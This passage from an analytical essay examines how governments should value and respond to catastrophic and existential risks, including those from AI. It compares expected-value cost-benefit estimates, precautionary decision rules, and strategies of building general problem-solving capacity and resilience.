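- it should choose the unfamiliar option if *m* × *U* is less than *A*;
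- otherwise the sums do not settle the choice.

Suppose that *A* is 5 and *m* is 0.2. If the safe option would do better by between 30 and 100 in the residual case, multiplying these limits by *m* gives 6 and 20. Both exceed *A*, so the society should choose the safe option, even though the known possibilities taken together favour the unfamiliar one. If the limits are 0 and 20, the products are 0 and 4, and it should choose the unfamiliar option. If they are 10 and 100, the products are 2 and 20, which fall on either side of *A*, so the society needs another rule, such as minimax regret, for which Dominitz and Manski give a similar test. They also tried weighting maximin in this way and found that giving a possibility more weight can make the rule switch away from the option that would be best if that possibility were true.

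A decision-maker has to get the weight and the limits from somewhere, and the authors admit that it may be hard to put a weight on something nobody can describe. The calculation does show how much the case for precaution depends on the condition Grant and Quiggin attach to it. If the safe option might do worse in the residual case, *L* is negative, and comparing weighted sums can no longer favour that option over one that is ahead on the known possibilities. For example, a society that gave up a technology might later need it against a danger nobody had foreseen.

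## The case for weighing costs against expected losses

Phillips-Robins imagines a new heart drug that will most likely save thousands of lives over ten years. Experts see a 0.001% chance that the trials missed a serious long-term danger, in which case millions of patients would suffer. A regulator who followed maximin would look only at that worst case and reject the drug. A regulator who used expected value would multiply the harm by its probability. If the worst case harmed five million people, the expected number harmed would be 50, against thousands saved, and approval looks right. Supporters of expected value want societies to treat existential risks the same way, even when the probability is only a rough estimate. They answer the objection that nobody knows the probability by arguing that anyone who makes a decision has already assumed one.

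### Why a regulator cannot avoid probabilities

The economist Milton Friedman rejected Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. He argued that even if people refuse to put a number on a danger, we can treat them as if they had assigned a probability to every conceivable event. Phillips-Robins gives the example of New Yorkers who say that nobody can know the chance of a terrorist attack on the subway tomorrow, but who go to work anyway. If they thought an attack at all likely, they would stay at home. On this view, a government that permits research on dangerous pathogens has bet that the benefits outweigh the danger, even if no official wrote down a figure.

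Decision theorists have a more formal argument, known as the Dutch book. Suppose an official is willing to buy or sell two tickets at fixed prices. One costs $30 and pays $100 if a particular laboratory leaks a virus within ten years. The other costs $60 and pays $100 if it doesn't. A bookmaker can buy both from her for $90 and be sure of collecting $100, because one of them must pay. She can avoid a guaranteed loss only if her two prices add up to $100, as they would if she had derived them from probabilities that add up to one. More generally, a bookmaker can make a guaranteed profit from anyone whose betting prices break the rules of probability.

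The argument assumes that she will always take one side of a bet. Many critics find this far-fetched, since a sensible person may decline to bet on strange events. She might put the chance of a leak between 20% and 70%. She would then buy the first ticket for $20 or less, sell it for $70 or more, and refuse to trade at any price in between. By the same reasoning, she would sell the second ticket only for $80 or more. The bookmaker would have to pay at least $150 for a guaranteed $100, so he cannot exploit her, even though she has not settled on a single probability.

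Phillips-Robins replies that regulators cannot avoid choosing. A pedestrian at a crossing must either cross or wait, and a policymaker who does nothing about climate change has also chosen a policy, which will harm society if she has chosen badly. He is right that she has to choose, but it does not follow that she needs a single probability. In the invented table, an official who builds general capacity acts like someone who puts the danger between 14% and 50%, and her choice fits every figure in that range equally well. An official who follows maximin restricts the technology, as would someone who thought the danger more likely than not, but she may have no opinion about how likely it is. Estimates can also satisfy the Dutch book argument without being accurate. A bookmaker cannot exploit an official who puts a leak at 1% and no leak at 99%, or one who puts them at 60% and 40%.

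The philosopher Adam Elga pointed out a drawback of using ranges in 2010. Suppose someone offers the official a bet that loses $10 if the virus leaks and wins $15 if it does not, and straight afterwards a bet that wins $15 if it leaks and loses $10 if it does not. Together the bets guarantee her $5. Yet each has a negative expected value at some probability between 20% and 70%, so she may refuse both. A government could make the same mistake by rejecting two safety programmes because each looks like a waste of money on one view of the danger. The official can avoid the mistake by considering the two bets together, so people who use ranges have a particular reason to judge policies as a package.

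The dispute makes no difference to many decisions, because a precaution may be worth its cost at every probability in the range. The best-known cost-benefit estimates for existential risk are meant to show something similar, that governments would be justified in spending much more than they do now, even on cautious figures.

### What the calculations recommend

Governments already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. American agencies calculate it mainly from the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to cut their own risk of dying by one in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life, and the federal government generally uses $10 million, according to Gilson (2026).

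In a country of 340 million people, a programme that cuts the probability of everyone's extinction by 0.1 percentage point saves 340,000 lives in expectation, worth $3.4 trillion at $10 million each. If officials can say only that the reduction lies between 0.01 and 0.1 percentage point, the value lies between $340 billion and $3.4 trillion, and a programme that costs $100 billion still passes a cost-benefit test. The calculation excludes people not yet born, but it assumes that each person would pay $10,000 for the 0.1-point reduction, or $40,000 for a family of four. Economists usually measure what people pay for risk reductions a tenth of this size, and people may not be willing or able to pay ten times as much for a reduction this large.

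Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, used a much lower value in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). His "minimum estimate" of the cost of human extinction, which Phillips-Robins cites, was $600 trillion, or less than $100,000 for each person then alive. One of his examples was the risk that a particle accelerator would create a "strangelet", a structure of quarks that could collapse the Earth into a hyperdense sphere. Some scientists had suggested that there was a tiny chance of this. If the chance were one in ten million a year, the expected loss would be $60 million a year, which officials could compare with the value of the research.

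Posner also ran the calculation backwards for dangers whose probability nobody knows. He divided a government's annual spending on preventing a catastrophe by the loss the catastrophe would cause, which gives the probability implied by the spending. A government that spends $6 million a year to prevent a loss of $600 trillion is acting as if the catastrophe had a one in a hundred million chance of happening each year, assuming the spending would eliminate the danger. Officials can then consider whether they believe that probability. The method applies Friedman's "as if" reasoning and requires an estimate only of the loss.

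Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply ordinary cost-benefit analysis to catastrophes that would kill at least five billion people. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates that the next hundred years carry a 10% risk of an existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% risk of one from an engineered pandemic, and a 5% risk of a full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a risk of about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade if the risk is constant. The average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

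Shulman and Thornley list measures that the American government could take, including prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect the whole list to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to cut the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage point. They value that reduction as follows:

- Five billion deaths in a world of fewer than nine billion people means that each American's risk of death falls by at least five ninths of 0.1 point, or about 0.055 point.
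- Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 expected lives.
- At $7 million a life, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the whole benefit arrives only after ten years, and future benefits lose 7% of their value a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

About 80% of the benefit would go to Americans who are already alive, and their share alone, $517 billion, exceeds the cost.

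The weakest figure is the 0.1 percentage point reduction in risk, which they support with a thought experiment. They claim that the measures would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least one of a thousand worlds that resemble ours as far as anyone can tell. They call this a low bar and think 0.5 points is a better estimate. The measures would break even at about 0.06 points on their cautious assumptions, or about 0.025 points with the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate. A reader who thinks the measures would reduce the risk by less than that, or that the underlying risk is much smaller than Ord believes, can reject the conclusion without rejecting the method.

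Their argument about pandemics is more secure because it doesn't depend on forecasting anything unprecedented. Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion by one estimate, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. Cutting the yearly chance of another from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the pandemic measures on their list would cost.

The economist Charles Jones reaches far larger sums. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, imagines a representative person who divides her income between consumption and safety for ten years, after which AI may kill everyone. Spending on safety lowers the risk, with diminishing returns. She should increase it until another dollar would do her as much good if she consumed it. If *s* is the share of income that goes to safety, this means that *s*/(1 − *s*) equals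 the product of three numbers:

- the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%;
- the risk itself;
- the value of her remaining life, measured in years of consumption.

Jones regards 0.01 and 1% as low values for the first two factors. Multiplying them by 180, the value of remaining life in years of consumption, gives 1.8%.

Jones's full model starts from a 1% risk and assumes that spending could eliminate at most half of it. Spending an entire year's income on safety would lower the risk to 0.75%. On these assumptions, a society should spend 15.8% of its income on safety every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. If people also cared about one future generation as large as the present one, the share would rise to 29.5%. For comparison, Jones notes that Americans gave up nearly 4% of national income by limiting their activity during the Covid-19 pandemic,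 when the risk of death was about 0.3%.

Nobody has measured how much safety a given sum would buy, so Jones ran the model ten million times with different values. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of national income and was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs. But in a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was very small or the spending too ineffective. It also drops to zero if the initial risk is 0.1% instead of 1% and his other assumptions are unchanged. In this model, a society that overestimates the risk tenfold might therefore spend about a sixth of its income on safety when it should spend nothing. Jones told Gilson that he could not say what the right amount was, only that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". His minimum of 1% of American national income is more than $310 billion a year, nearly eight times the yearly cost of Shulman and Thornley's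 programme.

### American guidance in 2026

Federal agencies that use such figures to justify a major regulation must follow Circular A-4, issued by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The Biden administration revised it in 2023, but the government rescinded the revision in January 2025 and went back to the 2003 text (Cordes 2026, *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*). Agencies may therefore once again defer a decision until they have better data, under the provision described earlier. OMB's *Circular No. A-4, Regulatory Analysis* (2003) has no separate rules for catastrophic or existential risk. Phillips-Robins proposed adding some in 2022, when the same text was in force. An agency in 2026 must still analyse a danger of extinction under the same rules as any other uncertain harm.

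Two of those rules reduce the value of preventing a global catastrophe. First, agencies focus on benefits to US citizens and residents and report effects abroad separately, so the main analysis of a measure that protected everyone on Earth would count about 4% of the people it protected. Second, agencies discount future benefits at 3% and 7% a year, although they may show results at a lower rate when a rule affects later generations. Preventing a loss of $1 trillion a century from now is worth about $52 billion today at 3%, and just over $1 billion at 7%. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the 2023 text set a default rate of 2%, which would give about $138 billion, and allowed agencies to take a global point of view.

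Shulman and Thornley discounted at 7% and counted only Americans, so their programme still passes under the 2003 rules. Agencies' neglect of these risks may be the larger obstacle. In 2022 Phillips-Robins wrote that there were no public regulatory assessments of the value of mitigating pandemics, preventing bioterrorism or regulating hostile AI. The Supreme Court has also allowed agencies to treat small and uncertain risks of disaster as zero in some circumstances. Phillips-Robins's amendment would have required agencies to calculate the value of reducing such risks. Wherever the result rested on a low probability of an enormous loss, they would also have had to support it with a convincing argument in words, which he wanted because expected value can give strange answers in such cases.

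### When the expected loss has no limit

Many dangers have fat tails, meaning that extreme outcomes are much more likely than under a bell curve. Phillips-Robins illustrates this with American share prices, whose largest monthly rise between 1871 and 2021 was about 50%. Under a bell curve with the same average and spread, the largest would have been about 16%. Global warming may also have a fat tail. The United Nations' climate panel estimated a 90% chance that a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the planet by between two and five degrees, which leaves about a 5% chance of more warming. Under a bell curve there would be little chance of more than six degrees, but with a fat tail the chance of more than ten could exceed 1%.

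In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman showed how a fat tail can make the expected loss infinite, a result he called the dismal theorem. Economists usually assume that a dollar matters more to people the poorer they are. In one standard version, the utility of consuming an amount *c* is −1/*c*, which falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Suppose consumption today is 1, and there is a 1% chance that it falls to a tenth, a 0.1% chance that it falls to a hundredth, a 0.01% chance that it falls to a thousandth, and so on. The losses of utility are 9, 99, 999 and so on. Multiplying each loss by its probability gives contributions to the expected loss of 0.09, 0.099, 0.0999 and so on. Each further step adds about 0.1, so the total has no limit.

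If the probabilities instead shrank as they do under a bell curve, they would go from 1% to one or two in a million, and then to one or two in a trillion. Nearly all of the expected loss would come from the first step. But Weitzman argued that people rarely have enough observations to rely on a bell curve. Even if the true distribution is a bell curve, anyone estimating its spread from limited data should allow for having underestimated it, which fattens the tail. Taken literally, the theorem implies that society should give up almost all of its income to remove the danger.

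William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economic modelling of climate change, replied that the theorem holds only in special cases, where the tail is fat enough and utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Anyone with such a utility function would pay nearly everything they owned to remove the slightest chance of total destitution, and people do not behave like that. Phillips-Robins likewise argues that the loss cannot exceed the loss from extinction, and that people who accept some risk of death for other benefits do not treat death as infinitely bad.

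A limit makes the expected loss finite, but the answer then depends on the limit chosen. In the example above, stopping after three steps gives an expected loss of about 0.3, and stopping after thirty gives about 3. Weitzman knew that a limit would remove the infinity, but he thought this dependence was itself the problem. This is less of a problem for estimates based on statistical lives. If 340 million Americans died, the loss at $10 million each would be $3.4 quadrillion, so a 1% risk of that is an expected loss of $34 trillion, whatever the shape of the tail. Jones's model uses a utility function of Weitzman's type, but it avoids the infinity because everybody dies at once instead of living through ever deeper poverty. A fat tail can still make the 1% itself hard to determine.

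### More than one catastrophe

Analysts normally evaluate projects one at a time and approve each whose benefits exceed its costs. In 2015, the economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed that this approach can lead to bad decisions when a society faces several major catastrophes.

Suppose there are two independent dangers, and people would permanently give up 40% of their consumption to remove either one. Removing each would cost 30%, so each project is worth its cost when judged separately. In Martin and Pindyck's model, with the utility function used above, we must convert the share *w* that people would give up for one project into *w*/(1 − *w*) before adding it to another. This gives 0.4/0.6, or 0.67, for each danger and 1.33 for both. Converting the total back into a share gives 1.33/2.33, so people would give up 57% of their consumption to remove both dangers, not the 80% we would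 get by adding the two shares directly.

Once the society has removed one danger, people would give up only about 29% of their remaining consumption to remove the other, but removing it would still cost 30%. The society should therefore remove only one. Each danger would do the most harm to people whom the other had already impoverished, so removing either makes the other less harmful. An analyst who looked at only one project would miss this.

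The effect is strong only when the sums are large. If people would pay 2% of their consumption to remove each of two dangers, removing one lowers what they would pay to remove the other only to 1.96%. Shulman and Thornley's programme would take little more than 0.1% of American national income, so it is hardly affected. The effect matters much more for Jones's figure of 15.8%. If engineered pandemics and nuclear war each justified as much spending on their own, the three programmes would together take 47% of national income, and defending each one separately would not justify that total.

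### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

In the thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to return tomorrow with a reward so large that even a one-in-a-trillion chance of getting it is worth more than the wallet. If you think the chance is smaller, he can promise more. Someone who maximises expected value therefore seems obliged to hand over the wallet. By the same reasoning, anyone could stop a project by suggesting that it might end the world. Phillips-Robins describes a more realistic choice between an air-pollution programme that will very probably save a few thousand lives and research with a small, uncertain chance of preventing terrorists from developing a weapon that could wipe out humanity.

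Ordinary scepticism removes part of the problem. People who have seen many policies know roughly how much good policies do, and they should trust a new estimate less the more uncertain it is. Suppose that the benefits of policies follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the standard error of any new estimate is as large as the estimate itself. Combining the two by Bayes' rule turns an estimate of *x* into *x*/(1 + *x*²). A claimed benefit of 1 becomes 0.5, a claim of 10 becomes about 0.1, and a claim of 100 becomes about 0.01, so above 1, a larger claim implies a smaller expected benefit. Phillips-Robins appeals to models of this kind. However, if a few policies have enormous effects, the curve has a fat tail and large claims should be discounted less.

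The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas argue that no general rule for these cases is satisfactory. They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. She can exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability of 99.9% × 99.9%, and so on. Each exchange multiplies the years by ten and takes away only a thousandth of her chance of getting them, so refusing seems foolish. Yet after 50,000 exchanges she will almost certainly die at once, because her ticket has less than one chance in a billion trillion of working.

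Beckstead and Thomas call her reckless if she accepts every exchange and is content with the last ticket, because she will then give up any certain good for a tiny chance of a large enough reward. They call her timid if she stops at some point, because she then refuses to give up a thousandth of her chances no matter how much the reward increases. She can avoid being either only by holding that each ticket is better than the one before but that the last is worse than the first. This violates transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

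The philosopher Bradley Monton accepted a form of timidity in 2019. He argued that people should treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero, partly because each person has only one life. Someone who could accept the mugger's offer trillions of times might gain overall, but someone who can accept it only once will almost certainly lose a wallet and get nothing back. Monton thought that people could reasonably set different thresholds and put his own at about one in two quadrillion. In the 18th century, the French naturalist Buffon had suggested one in 10,000.

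A threshold as high as Buffon's would lead governments to make mistakes. If Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion were divided into 10,000 grants of $40 million each, and the whole programme cut the risk by one in a thousand, the average grant would cut it by one in ten million. An official who ignored any chance below one in 10,000 would approve the programme but reject the average grant in it. She could apply the threshold only to whole programmes, but then she would need to know what counts as one.

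In 2022, Hayden Wilkinson defended recklessness, which he calls fanaticism. He accepts that it is hard to believe but thinks the alternatives are worse. Suppose somebody judges her choices by the total value of everything that ever happens, and doesn't know how good life was in ancient Egypt. If she rejects fanaticism, whether she should take a gamble today can depend on how the Egyptians lived, although she can't affect their lives. She may even have to refuse the gamble while she is ignorant about some distant civilisation, even though she knows she would take it whatever she learned. These objections to rejecting fanaticism are serious for a philosopher who evaluates the whole history of the universe, but they matter less to a government that compares the effects of its policies on its citizens.

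None of these arguments justifies ignoring a 1% risk, which is about twenty trillion times Monton's threshold. A one-in-a-trillion risk also causes little difficulty if the stakes are limited. With Posner's figure of $600 trillion for the loss, the expected cost is $600. Such a risk can dominate policy only if the possible loss is many orders of magnitude larger than any estimate based on the people now alive.

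### Counting everyone who might ever live

Some advocates of reducing existential risk do put the loss that high. Bostrom calculated in 2013 that a billion people at a time could live on Earth for another billion years, which would allow 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. By that figure, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth as much as saving a hundred million lives.

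Shulman and Thornley think a democratic government could not act on this argument. It would justify paying scientists high salaries to stop working on slightly risky technologies, building underground colonies whose residents could never leave, and cutting pensions and medical care to fund these measures. Voters would soon remove a government that tried. They also expect that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, if governments followed it, would reduce existential risk by almost as much. Governments could still build refuges for the sake of later generations, as far as citizens were willing to pay for them.

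The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the valuation itself. Suppose every century of human life has the same value *v* and humanity faces the same risk of extinction *r* in each century, starting with this one. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. At a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth only four centuries of human life. If people cut this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leave later risks unchanged, the expected value rises to *v*(1 − *r* + *fr*)/*r*, a gain of *fv*. Even removing all of this century's risk is therefore worth no more than one century of human life.

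If the risk of extinction is the same in every century, the value of preventing extinction in this one does not depend on how large that risk is. People who think the risk is high have no more to gain, because a later catastrophe will probably cut short the future they save. Bostrom's figure is based on a future of a billion years, or ten million centuries, but a constant risk of 1% a century gives humanity an expected future of only 99 centuries. This does not affect Shulman and Thornley's calculation or Jones's main estimate, since neither depends on how many people will live in later centuries.

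The stakes are again about as large as Bostrom claims if the risk is high now but will soon fall to almost nothing and stay there. Many who accept stakes that large believe humanity is in such a "time of perils", but Thorstad finds the arguments for this weak. The economists Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell have developed one of these arguments, that societies spend more on safety as they grow richer. Jones notes in describing their work that, if this is so, it may be best to speed up economic growth to get through the dangerous period sooner.

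## The case for building general problem-solving capacity

The hope that growth will make societies safer is much older than the models of Aschenbrenner and Trammell. People who put general capacity first argue that nobody can foresee most of the dangers that will matter, so a society should build the wealth, knowledge and institutions it needs to solve problems as they come. They also argue that it should hesitate to give up any of these to prevent a disaster that may never happen.

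Proponents of building general problem-solving capacity usually rely on three claims, each of which needs its own test. The first is that nobody can rank doom scenarios in advance, so debating them yields little. The second is that general capacity also protects people against threats that nobody listed. The third is that disputes over scenarios rest on worldviews that evidence will not change, so governments should choose measures that all sides can accept.

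### Learning from error

Much of the reasoning for this case comes from the philosopher Karl Popper's *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). Popper opposed redesigning a whole society from a blueprint. He favoured what he called piecemeal social engineering, in which a reformer picks an urgent evil, such as poverty among the unemployed, and changes one institution to deal with it. The reformer can then compare the result with what she expected, and if the reform fails, the damage is small and she can undo it. A government that changes everything at once cannot tell which change caused which result. Popper also argued that nobody can predict the long-run course of history, because it depends on future discoveries, and anyone who could predict a discovery in detail would already have made it.

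In 1959 the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that officials already work in small steps, and that they are right to. His article *The Science of "Muddling Through"* describes an ideal official who ranks all her values, lists every possible policy and works out the consequences of each. Real officials don't have the time or knowledge to do this, so they compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, try one, and expect to try again. Because each step is small, they can usually correct a mistake before it becomes serious.

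Popper and Lindblom described incremental problem-solving, in which people take small, reversible steps and correct errors as they appear. This method helps build general capacity, a stock of resources that includes knowledge, because societies acquire much of their knowledge by trying things and failing. Popper favored small steps because their failure would do little damage, so the method cannot safely be used for experiments whose failure would be final.

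Another political scientist, Aaron Wildavsky, applied this kind of reasoning to dangerous technologies in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted anticipation, or predicting and preventing dangers, with resilience, by which he meant learning from error how to bounce back in better shape. He agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but thought resilience was usually the better strategy. If regulators permit only what is already known to be safe, nobody can learn from trials, and old hazards that a new method might have removed continue to do harm. In an earlier book, Wildavsky and the anthropologist Mary Douglas had argued that suppressing a risk in one place often shifts it to people who have no experience of handling it.

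His preference also makes sense as a way to spend a limited budget. Suppose a society has 100 units of resources and faces 50 possible dangers, and nobody knows which one of them will occur. If it prepares equally for all of them, it spends only two units on the one that occurs. If it keeps its resources available for any danger, it can spend all 100 once the danger appears. General capacity is the better choice unless a unit spent beforehand does more than 50 times as much good as a unit spent afterwards. If people can narrow the list to five dangers, the threshold falls from 50 to five. And if the danger kills everyone before they can respond, spending afterwards does no good at all, so even two units of preparation are better.

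The physicist David Deutsch told Horgan in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch* that all evils are due to lack of knowledge, and that only the laws of physics set insuperable limits to creating more of it. His priorities for responding to climate change are therefore geoengineering first, protecting people against the effects of warming second, and cutting carbon dioxide emissions third. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that a society that took precaution seriously would innovate. The civilisations that perished in the past were poor and ignorant, he says, and caution about innovation would have kept them so. Innovation would have helped them, and he thinks the same policy suits us because our own knowledge may have equally dangerous gaps.

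This is a good argument against blanket precaution, which slows the discovery of remedies along with everything else. It is much weaker against a restriction on one line of research, because a society that stops making viruses more contagious can still innovate in nearly every other field. Deutsch's optimism also leaves out timing, because even if every problem has a solution that people could discover, a problem may kill them before they discover it.

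### Could anyone have picked the right threat?

Some people who think existential risk matters enormously also favour general capacity. In *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, the philosopher Nick Beckstead (2013) argued that what matters most is how our descendants develop over millions, billions and trillions of years, but he did not think this meant people should concentrate on particular catastrophes. In a talk the same year, *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future*, he distinguished efforts aimed at specific pivotal challenges from efforts to improve humanity's capacity to deal with a wide range of them. EA Forum's *Broad vs. narrow interventions* explains the difference by the number of ways an intervention can produce its benefit. Promoting peace could reduce existential risk in countless ways, while handing out bed nets saves lives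 only by keeping mosquitoes off people.

Beckstead imagines someone in 1500 who reads about telephones in a novel and wants future generations to have good long-distance communication. Drafting telephone designs would waste his time, since he knows nothing about how telephones might work. He would do better to become a teacher, or to resist political and religious threats to science, and leave the invention to people who know more. The essayist Gwern Branwen applies the same idea to an Englishman in 1500 who wanted to save humanity from destruction. He might have spent his life studying the Devil and the Apocalypse, which would have achieved nothing. If he had worked, invested or made a scientific discovery, he would have contributed a little to the growth that later produced vaccines and space programmes.

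These examples show how badly people can choose when they know very little, but they have two weaknesses. First, they involve goods like the telephone, which is still useful if it arrives a century late, while a vaccine has to arrive before everyone has died. Second, Beckstead chose the broad goods on his list with hindsight. A well-meaning person in 1500 could easily have believed that future generations would most need religious unity.

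Toby Ord replies that comparisons with earlier centuries may mislead, because most of today's existential risk comes from technologies developed since about the middle of the 20th century. People could work on preventing nuclear war in 1960 but not in 1500. Ord also points out that broad efforts already receive tens of thousands of times more money than targeted ones. Suppose the ratio is 10,000 to one, and that each doubling of the money for either kind reduces existential risk by a fixed amount. An extra dollar then does more good in broad efforts only if doubling their funding reduces the risk over 10,000 times as much as doubling the funding for targeted ones. This is a strong reason for a donor to support targeted work. It doesn't settle whether a government should ban a technology, since a ban may cost far more than the research that donors fund.

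People can now rank some dangers besides asteroids, at least coarsely. Baum (2015), in *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats*, observes that danger from a superintelligent AI looks more probable than danger from powerful extraterrestrials, because people are actively working on AI. Debate can also lead to useful work, such as the asteroid catalogue. The epistemic claim is therefore too strong, though a more modest version is hard to deny. A list of catastrophes drawn up in 1900 would probably have omitted nuclear war and engineered viruses, and today's lists may have gaps as large. But nobody can use this to show that the missing dangers outweigh the known ones, because that would itself be a ranking of scenarios.

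### Growing out of danger

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thinks much of the danger is missing from lists of known risks. In *Empowerment and Catastrophic Risk* (2013), he argued that economic and technological development helps against unimagined threats as well as known ones. It clearly helps against asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural pandemics, which it doesn't make more likely. Development also creates dangers, such as engineered pandemics, but he argued that faster growth shortens the time between the danger appearing and a remedy becoming available.

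The effect could be large. Suppose that at the present pace a dangerous technology will arrive in 20 years and its remedy in 40, and that each year in between carries a 1% chance of catastrophe. The total chance is about 18%. If everything happened twice as fast, the technology would arrive in ten years and the remedy in 20, and the chance would fall to about 10%. (Karnofsky considered only slight or moderate changes in pace, so doubling it exaggerates the benefit he had in mind.)

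The result depends on what sets the pace of the remedy. If the remedy is a treaty that takes 40 years to negotiate however fast the economy grows, doubling the pace of technology brings the danger forward to year ten but leaves the remedy at year 40. The gap becomes 30 years and the chance of catastrophe rises to about 26%. If each experiment, rather than each year, carries the risk, and the faster society does the same experiments in half the time, the chance stays at 18%. Karnofsky accepted that slower development might be safer if people had identified a danger early and had a promising plan to avert it, but in 2013 he knew of no compelling example. Anyone who thinks that advanced AI or pathogen research is now such an example can accept his reasoning but reject his conclusion for that technology.

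The next year, in GiveWell's *The moral value of the far future* (2014), Karnofsky added an argument from history. The developments that look most valuable in retrospect, such as the steam engine, came from people pursuing fairly immediate and tangible goods, and he knew of few great benefits that came from speculation about the distant future. People who do tangible good also find out sooner whether they are succeeding, and learn from it. He thought that people who see no convincing way to make a huge difference to the future should therefore make a small but robust difference to the present. However, prevented catastrophes leave little trace in the historical record, so the successes of targeted work will tend to be undercounted. Karnofsky did not rule out such work, and was investigating global catastrophic risks as an area for philanthropy at the time.

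The economist Robin Hanson objected in a comment that saving resources for the future was also a very robust strategy. Money is the most general capacity, and at 2% interest $1,000 becomes about $1 million in 350 years. Karnofsky answered that he could not write conditions for spending money a century from now that he would trust to reflect his values. He also doubted that the interest measured real benefits, since much of it may only compensate people for waiting. His answer applies to general capacity more widely, because a society that leaves wealth to its descendants relies on them to recognise the danger and spend the wealth well.

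### Threats nobody listed

Baum's study, the most direct test of the practical claim, compares two ways of dealing with threats. In the risk approach, people try to reduce the probability and size of losses, while in the resilience approach they try to help a system absorb a disturbance, adapt to it or recover. Baum finds the two about equally suitable for threats that are unknown or that nobody can quantify, although some writers prefer resilience for these. If people know nothing about a threat, they can analyse neither the risk nor their resilience to it, but usually they know something and can use both approaches.

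Baum uses Venice during the Black Death as an example of partial knowledge. The Venetians knew nothing about bacteria, but they could see that something was spreading a disease that was killing many people. They quarantined incoming ships, which Baum counts as both risk management and resilience. He thinks little could increase humanity's resilience to a superintelligent AI, or to extraterrestrials much more powerful than humanity, so people would do better to reduce the probability of such threats.

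A defender of general capacity can answer that a society may be resilient without having analysed its resilience. A full granary helps a town through a famine whether the cause is drought, war or a volcano, and nobody has to predict which. This is the best support for the practical claim, but the granary works because these disasters all cause a food shortage. General capacity covers an unlisted threat when the threat does harm in a familiar way, and Baum's hardest cases are threats that might do harm in an unfamiliar one.

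Learning from error also requires that someone survive it. In *Resilience*, which draws on Wildavsky, Marchant and Stevens (2017) distinguish a system's ability to limit harm from its ability to recover. After a storm, for example, the first can be measured by how many households lost power, and the second by how quickly the company restored it. Recovery is impossible after an extinction, so only the ability to limit harm matters. People may still learn from smaller failures first, but Wildavsky made an exception for large-scale harm, which suggests that he did not expect trial and error to work for every risk.

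### Four ways to govern a technology

Marchant and Stevens, who are legal scholars, place resilience among four approaches to governing new technologies. Two operate ex ante, meaning before harm occurs, and two ex post, after it has begun. They also separate approaches that let a technology go ahead from those that hold it back, and give an example of where each should dominate:

| | Permissive | Prohibitive |
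|---|---|---|
| **Ex ante** | Risk analysis: a new chemical | Precaution: genetic modification of a flu virus |
| **Ex post** | Resilience: artificial intelligence | Liability: a crash involving a self-driving car |

Risk analysis suits a new chemical because laboratories can test it and estimate its danger fairly well. Sunstein and others object that precaution usually ignores the benefits of the technologies it blocks. Liability compensates victims, at least in principle, and deters careless firms. But someone whose lungs were damaged by carbon nanotubes would struggle to prove which firm made the nanotubes, and that firm might no longer exist.

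Resilience measures limit harm after something has gone wrong, but people must usually plan them in advance. Marchant and Stevens call some of them procedural, such as monitoring a product after its release, reviewing rules at fixed intervals, or letting a rule expire unless the legislature renews it. Others are substantive, such as stockpiles, backup systems, product recalls and "kill switches" that disable a harmful technology. Procedural measures depend on agencies being able to change course quickly, but according to *Advancing Resilience through Law* (2018), administrative law in most countries requires a slow and burdensome process whenever they do. An official who wants to muddle through in Lindblom's manner may therefore find that each small correction takes nearly as long as a big one.

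The paper recommends a mixture of all four approaches. It concedes that the case for acting beforehand is much stronger when the likely harm is serious and irreversible, so it puts the flu virus under precaution. It puts AI under resilience based on the 2017 judgement that the danger from superintelligence was "diffuse and distant". The classification therefore depends on a judgement about scenarios. The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) claims that leading AI models already give meaningful help to people who want to design and make pathogens. If that is right, the reasoning that put the virus under precaution also applies to some uses of AI.

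*Resilience to Unexpected Impacts of Emerging Risks* (Florin, 2018) recommends combining precaution with resilience when people know little about a threat that could do severe harm. Precaution keeps critical decisions reversible, and resilience increases the system's capacity to withstand a shock or adapt to new conditions. This combination is sensible, but the two conflict whenever a measure that builds capacity is irreversible.

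### Measures that all sides can accept

Lindblom noticed that politicians can agree on a policy without agreeing on its purpose. In his example, liberals in the US Congress supported old-age insurance to strengthen federal welfare programmes, while conservatives supported it to reduce union demands for private pensions. If the two groups had tried to agree on values first, they might never have passed anything.

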